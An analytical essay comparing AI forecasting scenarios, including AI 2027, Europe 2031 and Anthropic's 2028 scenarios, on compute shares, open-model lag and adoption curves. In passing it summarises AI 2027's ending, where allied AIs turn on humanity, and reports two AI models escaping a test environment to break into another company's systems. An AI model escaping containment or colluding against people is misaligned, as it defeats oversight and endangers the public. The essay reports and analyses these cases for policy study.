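Whether the reply works depends on the length of the lag, which can be roughly checked against the dates in the story. In July 2027, outside testers retrain the small public version of Agent-3 on biological data and find it alarmingly good at guiding amateurs towards a weapon. The US government believes that terrorists with the model's weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. If open developers trail by a year, they publish an equivalent model in July 2028, after the public release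 of superhuman AI in the slowdown ending. If they trail by six months, about the same lag as the other American companies in July 2027, they publish it in January 2028, four months before that release.

The problem also starts earlier than the reply implies. In the story's late 2025, Agent-1 could already give terrorists substantial help, and only its training to refuse prevents this. Users can remove that kind of training from an open model. The best Chinese models are about six months behind, and Dean describes the Chinese frontier as open source, so an open equivalent should arrive around mid-2026. The first AI that outclasses human programmers comes in March 2027, and OpenBrain keeps it to itself. Attackers would therefore have the tool for most of a year before strong defenders exist.

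None of this shows that an attack would succeed, and the critics may underrate how hard it is to turn advice into a weapon. But the reply answers the objection only for the last months of the story, and Kokotajlo and colleagues also needed to explain why nothing went wrong in 2026 and most of 2027.

### Who gets the defences

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also objects to the assumption about spread, focusing on what technology everyone else would have by the time an AI tries to kill them. He examines the means available to the AI, including biotechnology, hacking and persuasion, and concludes that its victory is "far from a slam dunk". He relies mostly on defensive technology, arguing that if AI makes attackers much stronger, it should also give other people better medicine and more secure computers.

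The race ending partly supports him. By 2029 the world has cures for most diseases, yet in mid-2030 engineered viruses kill nearly everyone. One might expect a society with medicine that good to resist more.

A commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a forum post where Kokotajlo shared the essay, replies that AI would produce all of these defences. In the race ending, the best AIs are allied against humans, and they could fail to produce a crucial defence or produce a poor one. The commenter thinks Buterin's picture requires many more independent powers than the story has, and doubts that even hundreds of top AI companies would be enough.

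In the story, medicine is used very widely but a single system supplies it, so the answer is convincing on the story's own terms. Buterin, however, questions those terms. Two leading AIs can unite through one secret deal, while ten AIs built by different people would need a much larger agreement that none of them revealed. Perhaps they could reach one, but AI 2027 fixes the number of leading AIs at two, so it can't show how much the outcome depends on that number.

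The Firefox repairs made with Mythos Preview protect anyone who uses the browser, which is some evidence that a defence can reach millions of people who have no access to the model behind it. But Anthropic decided who could build such defences, and the commenter worries about this kind of dependence.

### Chinese chips

AI 2027 counts China's own chip production, despite complaints that it neglects it. In a note to the story, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that China's AI computing power doubles in the year to mid-2026, from the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips to 3 million. Huawei's chips provide 800,000 of the added 1.5 million, so more than half of the growth is domestic. Smuggled chips provide 450,000 and legal imports 250,000. Kokotajlo and colleagues also assume that Chinese chips are about three years behind the best made in Taiwan and are harder to combine into large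 systems.

This answers the charge of neglect but not the worry behind it, because the assumption about chips depends on the assumption about speed. A new chip factory takes years to build, and the race in the story is practically over by early 2028, so any factory China started building in 2026 would make little difference by then. If AI progresses more slowly than in the story, Chinese factories have longer to catch up, and the projected fall in China's share of world computing power, from 12% in mid-2026 to 10% in August 2027, becomes harder to defend.

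### What the authors have revised

The speed of AI progress is the most revised part of *AI 2027*. A note added to the web version in July 2025 pushed back the median forecast for an AI that outperforms the best programmers by a year and a half. Another, from November 2025, explains that 2027 was the single most likely year for general AI in the forecasts at publication, and that the median forecasts were somewhat later.

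In early 2026 the AI Futures Project team checked its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace in the story (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75%, but the team considered that a worse indicator. The team calculated that at the 65% pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. It expected further delay because growth in computing power and research staff would slow.

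FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had predicted slower progress from the start, reports that the authors moved towards its position during 2025. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved back in the first quarter of 2026. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened their timelines slightly again, with somewhat more confidence.

These changes concern when AI will arrive, which is hard to separate from who will have it. Slower progress gives open developers, Chinese chipmakers and OpenBrain's American competitors more time, and it makes a six-month lag a smaller gap in capability. If the team moved the dates but kept the lags the same, it would in effect be assuming a more even race.

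The team has also turned from prediction towards proposals. The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative ideas for American regulation, in August. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could set the speed of the leading companies beforehand, whereas in the story a committee votes on it during a crisis.

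### The assumptions against events

If events move at 65% of the story's pace, December 2026 corresponds to about May 2026 in the story. China's nationalisation of AI research should then be about to begin, and the theft of Agent-2 should happen around the start of 2028. The absence of either is therefore not yet evidence against the scenario. However, the conversion uses only progress in 2025, and the team has since shortened its forecasts, which suggests that events may be further along.

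In June 2026, the Government Office for Science still counted several AI developers in China, though with close ties to the state. They could still merge into a single project, but they do not appear to have done so by the date in AI 2027.

The assumption that developers would withhold their best models has proved more accurate. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview nine months before OpenBrain first withholds a model in the story. But outside companies could use Mythos for their own products, while OpenBrain shares Agent-2 only with officials.

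The public debate about slowing AI development has also raised points that the story leaves out. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that by June 2026 Anthropic had called for the world to have an option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most capable AI. In July, Fortune (2026) covered a letter asking for such an option. The letter followed the disclosure that two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many of the signatories didn't want a pause, and that the companies wanted to be able to slow down later with support from a third party.

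In AI 2027, OpenBrain is so far ahead of its American rivals that its committee worries only about China. Several companies that want outside support for slowing down probably also worry about one another. An agreement among American companies would remove that worry but not the one about China. AI 2027 can't represent this difference because it deals with the other American companies only by merging them into OpenBrain.

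State involvement has taken a form that the story doesn't include. President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for evaluating leading models and giving early access to them, which is milder than the Oversight Committee. But Transformer also cites reports that senior officials discussed buying stakes in major AI companies, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested his company could give the government shares. In *AI 2027* the government gains a say over the models and leaves the profits with investors until it taxes them. A minority stake could give it part of the profits but little say over the models.

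## Compute shares and months of lead as numbers

Readers of *AI 2027* can examine OpenBrain's 20% share of the world's AI computing power without accepting the rest of the story. The figure rests on Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). Dean considers his projections of how many chips the world will have, and who will have them, relatively well informed and independent of the story's fast progress. Readers who disagree with one of his numbers can replace it and work out what changes, which they can't do with a score of 3 on an access axis. A lead in months, the number that separates Anthropic's two scenarios, has the same advantage. But both kinds of number depend on what is counted, and counting something different can easily double or halve the result.

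### Where the leader's 20% comes from

Dean measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of arithmetic. He estimates that the world had 10 million in March 2025 and projects 100 million by the end of 2027, which means growing about 2.25 times a year. He attributes a factor of 1.35 a year to better chips and 1.65 to higher production. He expects advanced packaging and fast memory to limit production. The factories that make the chips themselves could make more for AI, which used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in 2023.

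The leading AI company grows faster than the world because it also takes a larger share each year. Dean expects that share to grow about 1.5 times a year, which gives

2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4

Over three years, the company's computing power grows roughly 40-fold. Growth in the world's computing power accounts for a factor of about 10, and the company's larger share of it accounts for a factor of about 4. Elsewhere in the supplement, Dean says the share grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, which would make the total increase only about 31-fold.

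The world's supply of computing power can keep growing for a long time, but a company's share of it can't exceed 100%. A company that had 20% at the end of 2027 and kept multiplying its share by 1.5 each year would have all of it by the end of 2031. Its growth would have to slow towards the world's rate well before then. This limit matters little in *AI 2027*, where the race is nearly over by early 2028, but it would matter in a slower scenario.

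Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) applies the same reasoning to recent data. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and their computing power grew a third faster than the world's, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their computing power could grow fourfold each year only if the world more than doubled its spending on AI infrastructure annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

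### Owners and users

Dean lists the owners of chips separately from their users because several leading developers rent most of what they use. Microsoft rents chips to OpenAI, for example, and Amazon rents them to Anthropic. For illustration he assumes that OpenAI will be the leading company in 2027. His projections for the end of that year look like this:

| Company or country | Share of world computing power owned | Share used for advanced AI |
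|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6% | 20% |
| Google | 18% | 16% |
| Meta | 9% | 6% |
| xAI | 9% | 12% |
| China | 8% (four largest companies) | 12% |

OpenAI's figure covers all its compute use, while the figures for Google, Meta and China leave out some uses, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. The row for xAI contains a slip, since Dean says the company uses exactly what it owns.

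A government that wants to restrain a developer needs both columns. It may be able to act through the owner of the chips, who can refuse to renew a contract, but only the user's share indicates how large a model the developer could train. In Dean's projection, China's overall share of use stays at around 13%, but the part used for advanced AI rises from about 2% of the world total to 12% as the state redirects the country's chips to one national effort. A scenario that gave only national ownership would not show this change.

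Dean's assumption about xAI stopped being true in 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A list of chips by owner still puts those chips under xAI's parent company, SpaceX, although Anthropic, a direct competitor, is using them.

His forecast for the end of 2025 was otherwise fairly good. The comparison below also uses Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

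| | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, in H100-equivalents | 18 million | 20 million sold, of which 12 to 16 million in operation |
| Leading developer's use | 1.6 million, or 9% | 1.7 million, or 10% to 15% of those in operation |
| Growth of the stock during 2025 | 2.1 times | About 3 times |
| Google's share of ownership | Falling from 21% to 18% by 2027 | About 25% |

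Dean came close on the stock partly because two errors offset each other. He started from 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, when Epoch AI's figures imply about 7 million, and he expected slower growth. He also underestimated Google, which gets most of its computing power from chips it designs itself. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Dean's annual production figures grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4, so he was slightly too cautious here too.

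The data give less support to a single leader. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, so nobody outside the companies can be sure who had the most. Dean's own projection also puts Google close behind OpenAI. If OpenBrain is far ahead of its American rivals in the story, the reason is more its AI researchers than its chips.

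### Europe at 5% and at 15%

*Europe 2031* uses a region's share of computing power as its main number. Daan Juijn, Alex Petropoulos and six others wrote it in a personal capacity, mostly in their free time. Juijn and Petropoulos work at Arq Foundation, which paid for expenses such as the website and translation, and both previously worked on the Centre for Future Generations' AI publications. The group includes researchers, investors and people who have advised European governments, and it received no money from the AI industry. The scenario takes its format from *AI 2027*. It is "not meant to be a prediction", and the group says it hopes to spur Europe to act.

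The story follows two fictional characters from January 2025 to March 2031. In 2026 Europe is at first left out of the group allowed to use Anthropic's Mythos for cyber defence, and the White House starts choosing which foreign partners get new models early. In 2027 criminals use an open model as capable as Mythos for a wave of ransomware attacks. Organisations that had switched to weaker European AI suffer most. The United States and China then ban open models at the frontier, which leaves Europe more dependent on American companies. By 2029 chips are so scarce that Washington rations AI by country, and American cloud companies halve their supply to most of Europe. The EU can't agree on trade retaliation. In 2031 the White House demands control of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines every maker of advanced chips needs.

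Juijn and colleagues adapt Dean's model for their own compute forecast. They project that AI data centres will draw about 370 gigawatts (GW) worldwide by 2031, up from about 30 GW at the start of 2026. Their database of existing and announced European sites reaches almost 21 GW by 2031. These estimates are the basis for Europe's share of just over 5% in the main story, compared with 15% in the epilogue's alternative.

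Fifteen per cent of 370 GW is about 56 GW, so Europe would need some 35 GW on top of everything already announced. That extra 35 GW is more than the entire world had at the start of 2026. Juijn and colleagues don't think this would increase the world total, because chipmakers already produce nearly as much as they can. They assume that the United States' share would fall by around 9 percentage points and China's by around 1.5, with a smaller loss for the rest of the world.

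A finance ministry could use these numbers to estimate the cost of 35 GW or check whether the grid could carry it, but it would learn much less about what the extra capacity would achieve. Juijn and colleagues argue that foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a continent with a "meaningful share" of the world's computing power, but they don't say how large that is. In the main story, Europe's share rises to 8% in 2028, and Washington still rations its access in 2029. A 15% share might be enough to prevent this, but the story doesn't show 2029 with the higher share, so the reader has to take it on trust.

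The share measures compute located in Europe, but the argument depends on who controls it. Part of the increase in the epilogue comes from American companies that decide to build in Europe. If those companies owned the buildings and the chips, an American rationing order might still apply to them. Juijn and colleagues seem aware of this, since they recommend partnerships that keep the infrastructure under European jurisdiction and guarantee access to frontier AI. The terms of those contracts may matter more than whether Europe has 10% or 15%. Europe would also need American consent to buy the chips, and the plan for getting it relies on Europe's position in the supply chain, chiefly ASML. This could mean that ASML provides the leverage and Europe uses it to get the data centres.

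According to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, critics have complained that the story ignores AI safety. Juijn and colleagues reply that they focused on sovereignty deliberately, because a Europe without leverage can't reduce the risks of AI either. This is a fair defence of the topic, but it leaves open whether a third well-equipped region would slow a dangerous race or add another competitor to it.

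### How the unit changes China's position

China owns about 11.5% of the world's AI computing power when measured by the electricity its chips draw, but only about 5% when measured by the arithmetic they can do. Juijn and colleagues report both figures in a footnote and use electricity in their charts. They reason that policymakers plan data centres around the power supply, and that Europe and the United States use the same hardware, so measuring by electricity doesn't distort the comparison between them.

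It does distort comparisons with China. The two figures together imply how much arithmetic Chinese-owned chips do per watt, relative to everyone else's:

(5 / 95) ÷ (11.5 / 88.5) ≈ 0.4

The main story gives China about 15% of the world's capacity in gigawatts in 2031, nearly three times Europe's share. If Chinese chips still did 40% as much computation per watt as other chips, China would have about 6.6% of the world's computation and Europe about 6.2%. Under the same assumption, Europe would have nearly three times as much as China in the epilogue. Chinese chips may well become more efficient by 2031, but a European minister who read only the chart in gigawatts would get the wrong idea of which region is further behind.

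Other published figures for China vary even more. Epoch AI's ownership estimate counts chips that Chinese companies bought officially and excludes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. In October 2026, Epoch AI added a second method based on customs records. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, this method covers where chips have ended up since 2022, including chips that China makes itself. A Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, gives the same data by number of chips. The bank MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) gives another figure, citing Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve.

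| What the figure counts | China's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of chips that Chinese companies own | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Performance of chips located in China | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| Power draw of chips that Chinese companies own | 11.5% | Juijn and colleagues |
| Performance of chips that China uses, with smuggling and rental abroad | 12% to 14% | Dean |
| "Frontier AI compute" | 15% | MUFG |
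| Number of chips | 18% | 何 |

All of these figures could be roughly right. A scenario writer can therefore choose figures from the bottom of the table to get a close race, or from the top to get an easy American win.

Performance is itself an imperfect unit of compute. Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by their peak speed at one kind of arithmetic, which is a reasonable guide for training. Memory speed often matters more when companies run a finished model for customers, and Dean uses that measure to estimate how many AI copies OpenBrain could run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that new chips can improve far more at running models than their peak speed suggests. A region's share of the world's capacity to serve users could therefore differ from its share of training capacity.

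The latest customs data also raise doubt about whether the American share of computing power will fall, as *Europe 2031* projects. Juijn and colleagues expect it to drop a little below 70% by 2031 as the Gulf states, India and others build large sites. So far the share has risen. The United States received 72% of the computing power added worldwide since 2022, but 78% of that added in the first half of 2026. Many of the sites elsewhere have only been announced, so the trend may still reverse if they are built.

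### Anthropic's 12 to 24 months

Compute shares measure an input to AI. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 use a number closer to the result, which is how many months Chinese models trail American ones. In the first scenario, the United States leads by 12 to 24 months. An American company can release a model that is a leap like Mythos, and China gets nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the American lead is only a few months. China makes up for slightly weaker models by using them more widely in its economy and armed forces, and Chinese companies sell cheap models and data centres to much of the world.

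Anthropic asks for three sets of policies to bring about the first scenario:

- Stronger enforcement against chip smuggling, together with limits on Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres and on sales of chipmaking equipment.
- Penalties for distillation attacks, in which Chinese developers use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own on them.
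- Government help in selling American chips and models abroad.

Anthropic would gain from all three. Distillation copies the product it sells, and export promotion would bring it customers. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting chips rose by around 30% in 2026 as Anthropic and OpenAI rushed to secure more. Any chips that don't go to China ease a shortage that costs Anthropic money. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but a government should check whether people who don't sell AI reach the same conclusion.

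Anthropic answers two common objections to export controls. The first is that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls, and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The second is that scarcity forces Chinese researchers to find more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that finding such methods takes many experiments, which also need chips, so an advantage in computing power should compound over time.

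Recent experience fits that last claim poorly. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, the researcher Nathan Lambert is surprised that the best closed models haven't pulled further ahead of open ones since mid-2025, given how much more computing power the closed models' developers have, according to a summary by 4o4-ai. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese. Anthropic can reply that distillation and smuggling explain this, and they probably explain some of it.

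A rough calculation suggests how much the workarounds would have to explain. Epoch AI puts the growth in computing power behind the largest training runs at four to five times a year. If a developer has R times less computing power than its rival and everything else is equal, it reaches the same scale of training after

12 × ln R / ln 4 months

with fourfold growth. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China. The formula turns this into about 21 months, or 18 with fivefold growth, which falls neatly within Anthropic's range. But the customs data put the ratio at about 7 already, so the lead should now be 15 to 17 months. Anthropic itself puts it at "at least several months". Raising the ratio from 7 to 11 would add only three or four months. Most of a lead of 12 to 24 months would therefore have to come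 from blocking distillation and other shortcuts, and very little from widening the gap in chips.

This matters to legislators because they vote on the policies in separate bills. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to stop Chinese companies from using export-controlled chips remotely. The Senate had not passed it when Anthropic published its scenarios in May. Anthropic's first scenario includes every policy and its second includes none, so readers can't tell from them how many months of lead that bill alone would add.

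Anthropic also expects a larger lead to make AI safer. A company with a rival close behind may skip tests, and China might negotiate more seriously from a weaker position. Both claims seem plausible, although the American leaders in one ending of *AI 2027* refuse a treaty because they are winning.

### What a month is worth

A simple formula shows how much the pace of progress changes the gap in capability behind a given lead. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every T months among the leading systems, and that a follower takes the same path L months later. At any moment the leader is ahead by a factor of

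2^(L/T)

The UK government's 2026 report cites a doubling time of about seven months. The AI evaluator METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in November 2026.

| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 18 months | 5.9 times | 32 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 102 times |

Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months thus covers capability gaps from threefold to hundredfold. A country 12 months behind at the faster pace has a larger gap to close than a country 18 months behind at the slower pace. A government could stop all chip smuggling, keep the lead at 18 months, and still see the capability gap grow fivefold because progress had sped up.

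Both doubling times refer to the length of task that an AI can complete. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026. A follower 18 months behind would have a horizon of about four and a half hours if horizons doubled every seven months, or about 50 minutes if they doubled every 3.6 months.

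Those are large differences, but "32 times" does not mean 32 times more useful or powerful. A success rate of one half is far too low for work where errors have serious consequences. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, unlike running a ministry or negotiating a contract. Many jobs also don't need the longest horizon. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open and closed models are both good enough for tasks under eight hours.

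Task length also doesn't reflect how many copies of a model its owner can run or how long each can work. The Decoder describes tests by Lyptus Research in which OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex handled hacking tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and 10.5 hours with ten million. In the same tests, open models trailed by 5.7 months, which is also how long task lengths took to double, so the lag amounted to a factor of two. Using five times as many tokens made a bigger difference, a factor of about 3.4. The leader can use more tokens too, so a follower gains from this only if it has the chips. A scenario that gives a lead in months without a compute share therefore leaves out a major part of what decides the contest.

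The formula also assumes that the follower advances at the leader's pace. Using METR's data, Mozilla finds that horizons have doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, with open models 4.4 months behind. Open models would catch up in about 11 months if both rates continued, but that seems unlikely. A developer that learns from a stronger model's outputs will find it hard to overtake that model this way, and METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months suggests that the leaders have since sped up.

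### How far open-weight models trail

Most people who measure the open-weight lag look up when a closed model first reached an open model's score. Raschka (2026) uses this method to calculate the lag in days for models released since 2024 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests on one scale, and average the lag over several months. A LessWrong forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, compares 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

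Others cover only hacking, where a leaked or published capability is most obviously dangerous. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested models on individual tasks and on simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* has a separate estimate from October 2026.

| Source | Compared on | Lag |
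|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Scores of earlier closed models | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon's Ergo |
| Edwards and Emberson | Combined index | 4 months, up from 3 in October 2025 |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |
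| The Decoder, on AISI's analysis | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The three general estimates of the best open model's lag are quite close, ranging from three to four and a half months. Mozilla's figure is slightly larger than Epoch AI's, even though Mozilla campaigns for open software and might like the gap to look small.

The difference between public and private questions is more troubling. Developers can train a model, deliberately or by accident, on questions like those in a public test, and its score then overstates what it can do elsewhere. If open developers do this more than closed ones, the usual estimates of the lag are too short, perhaps by half. Lambert's impression is also that closed models are more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. Someone who plans around the everyday usefulness of open models might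 do better to assume a lag of eight months than four.

The lag also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. The research firm SemiAnalysis scored models relative to the best result of their period, set at 100. By this measure, open models took until July 2024 to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model from early in the ChatGPT era. Only five months later, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 roughly matched the much newer GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 against 95.5.

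When a closed model sets a new record, the lag of open models grows immediately in points but not in months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, five points above the previous record, so the gap between open and closed models grew by five points that day. The lag in months didn't change for existing open models, because it is counted from the date a closed model first reached the same score, and a new record doesn't change that date. The lag in months grows later if open developers take a long time to reach 174. It therefore shows how quickly open developers caught up with past models, and it can look reassuringly stable just after the frontier has jumped.

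All these estimates measure lag from the date outsiders can first use or test a closed model, so they understate the lag behind unreleased systems, as comparing the release dates of o1 and R1 did. This makes no difference to a bank choosing between products on sale, but for a scenario like *AI 2027*, the published lags are too short by however many months OpenBrain withholds its models.

In Raschka's review, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a lag of 93 days, and Amazon's Ergo has a lag of 177 days, almost twice as long. With capability doubling every 3.6 months, those lags correspond to capability gaps of about 1.8x and 3x. A defence ministry that refuses to run Chinese models and uses Ergo has a much longer lag than a start-up that will use any model, and a single global figure for the open-weight lag doesn't show this difference.

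AISI values the lag because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Epoch AI tested what happens near the end of that period by giving GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, security fixes that the makers of Firefox had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each and without human help. The same method failed on Chrome, but it might succeed with better instructions or a stronger model.

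Mythos had helped to repair Firefox months earlier, so Firefox users benefited from the head start. But until users received the update, each repair also showed attackers where to look. Against this kind of attack, a software maker gains more from cutting its delivery time from weeks to a day than from an extra month of lag.

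## Adoption rates in consultancy and economic scenarios

Economists and management consultants mostly write scenarios about AI's customers, rather than about its suppliers and their lead in months or share of computing power. They ask how many firms will use AI by a given year and how much more those firms will produce. They usually assume that someone will sell AI to those firms at an affordable price, so they treat diffusion as a matter of speed.

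### The S-shaped curve

New technologies tend to spread along a curve shaped like a stretched S. A few firms try the technology, many others copy them, and growth slows once most of the firms that could benefit have it. The usual formula is the logistic function:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−s(t − m)))

Here A(t) is the share of firms using the technology in year t, and K is the ceiling, the share that will ever use it. The midpoint, m, is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest. The steepness, s, sets how quickly the curve climbs. With a steepness of 0.5 a year, adoption at first grows by about 65% a year and takes just under nine years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling.

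Suppose two scenarios both have a ceiling of 50% and a steepness of 0.5, but one has its midpoint in 2032 and the other in 2040. Adoption in 2030 is then

50 / (1 + e^1) ≈ 13% with the 2032 midpoint

50 / (1 + e^5) ≈ 0.3% with the 2040 midpoint

Changing one parameter produces a fortyfold difference. The gap in percentage points is widest in 2036, when the shares are 44% and 6%, but by 2050 both scenarios have almost reached 50%. How much the speed of adoption seems to matter therefore depends heavily on the year the scenarios end.

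The ceiling on adoption is harder to judge than the speed, because the ceiling has little effect on the early part of the curve. The table compares the first scenario with one in which every firm eventually adopts AI and the midpoint comes a little later.

| Scenario | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling 50%, midpoint 2032 | 6% | 13% | 41% | 49% |
| Ceiling 100%, midpoint late 2033 | 5% | 13% | 65% | 96% |

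These two futures would look the same in a 2030 business survey. To find out whether half of all firms or all of them would eventually adopt AI, a government would have to wait several more years or look for evidence other than the adoption rate.

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) estimates that half of today's work activities could be automated at some point between 2030 and 2060. Its "midpoint" of 2045, roughly a decade earlier than in McKinsey's previous estimates, is the year halfway between those dates, not the midpoint of an adoption curve. If all of today's work could eventually be automated, 2030 and 2060 would be the midpoints of an early and a late adoption curve.

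McKinsey says elsewhere that these scenarios are meant to estimate the pace of actual adoption across the global workforce, but their range also covers how fast the technology develops and when it becomes cheap enough to use. A date near 2060 could mean that AI improved slowly, that it stayed expensive, or that firms were slow to use good, cheap systems. An employment ministry could do much more about slow firms than about slow research. The factors McKinsey names don't include who owns the software that would do half of the world's work.

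### Borrowing the pace of older technologies

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, separate these ingredients more clearly. They are economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and at Harvard's Growth Lab, and they estimate how much AI will add to real income per person over ten years. For each sector in each country, they calculate

productivity gain = gain per task × share of tasks exposed to AI × rise in adoption

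They set the gain per task at 30%, based on experiments with workers who used AI. In a sector where AI can speed up half of the tasks, the example curve with a 2032 midpoint has adoption rising by about 42 percentage points between 2026 and 2036, so productivity rises by 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.42, or about 6%. With the 2040 midpoint, adoption rises by only 6 points and productivity by less than 1%, because most of the gain comes after 2036.

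Filippucci and colleagues base the pace of AI adoption on that of earlier technologies. In their central scenario, AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did and adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of real income per person, depending on the country. The gains are about 40% lower on average if AI spreads at the pace of electricity, and about 50% larger if it spreads at the pace of mobile phones. Each country starts from its own estimated adoption rate, adjusted for factors such as skills and digital infrastructure. Trade patterns stay as they were in 2019 except where AI changes them, and the share of the population in work is constant.

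Because the model includes trade, it can also simulate a country that adopts no AI while every other country does, which is useful for a government that hopes to benefit from AI without using much of it. The country's imports become cheaper, but its exports compete with goods and services that are falling in price, so its people may be only slightly better off. Imports matter more when a country also adopts AI itself, accounting for up to half of the total gain in the OECD's Latin American and Central and Eastern European members.

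Filippucci and colleagues do not model AI suppliers or the production and cost of AI. They argue this is reasonable as long as competition among AI companies passes the gains on to users through low prices, which they think may hold for ten years unless "strong and persistent monopolistic features emerge". They also recommend low barriers to trade in digital services and see open-source models as a way to widen access, but none of their adoption scenarios includes a country losing access to the best models.

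### Poorer countries that catch up

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is more interested in which countries adopt AI than in how fast the world does. In the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025), its economists simulate the effects of AI up to 2040 under different degrees of catch-up by poorer countries. In a separate article, Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues, in *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*, describe three of the scenarios:

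- In technology divergence, gaps in digital infrastructure stay as they are, and highly skilled workers get the largest productivity gains.
- In policy catch-up, countries that are behind close half of the gap in infrastructure and policy. Simpler forms of AI also play a larger role, which helps medium-skilled workers most.
- In technology catch-up, those countries also move closer to the best-performing regions in how productively they use AI for a given task.

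The table gives the resulting gains in income compared with a world without these advances in AI. The world totals come from slides by the WTO (2026).

| Scenario | Low-income countries | Middle-income countries | High-income countries | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology divergence | 8% | 11% | 14% | 12.0% |
| Policy catch-up | 11% | 12% | 12% | 12.2% |
| Technology catch-up | 15% | 14% | Not much changed | 13.2% |

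The gain for low-income countries almost doubles between the top and bottom rows, but the world total rises by only about a percentage point because these countries produce so little of the world's output. Comparing the scenarios by world GDP alone therefore hides the effect of AI spreading to poor countries, which matters a great deal to their finance ministries and to development banks deciding whether to pay for their internet cables.

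The development bank would still have trouble using the comparison. Bacchetta and colleagues acknowledge that moving away from technology divergence changes two things at once. Infrastructure improves, and the type of AI changes from one that mostly helps highly skilled workers to one that helps others more. The second change explains why rich countries, which have more highly skilled workers, gain slightly less in policy catch-up. But it also means that nobody can say how much of the increase from 8% to 11% in poor countries comes from better infrastructure. A scenario with better infrastructure and the original type of AI would have separated the two effects.

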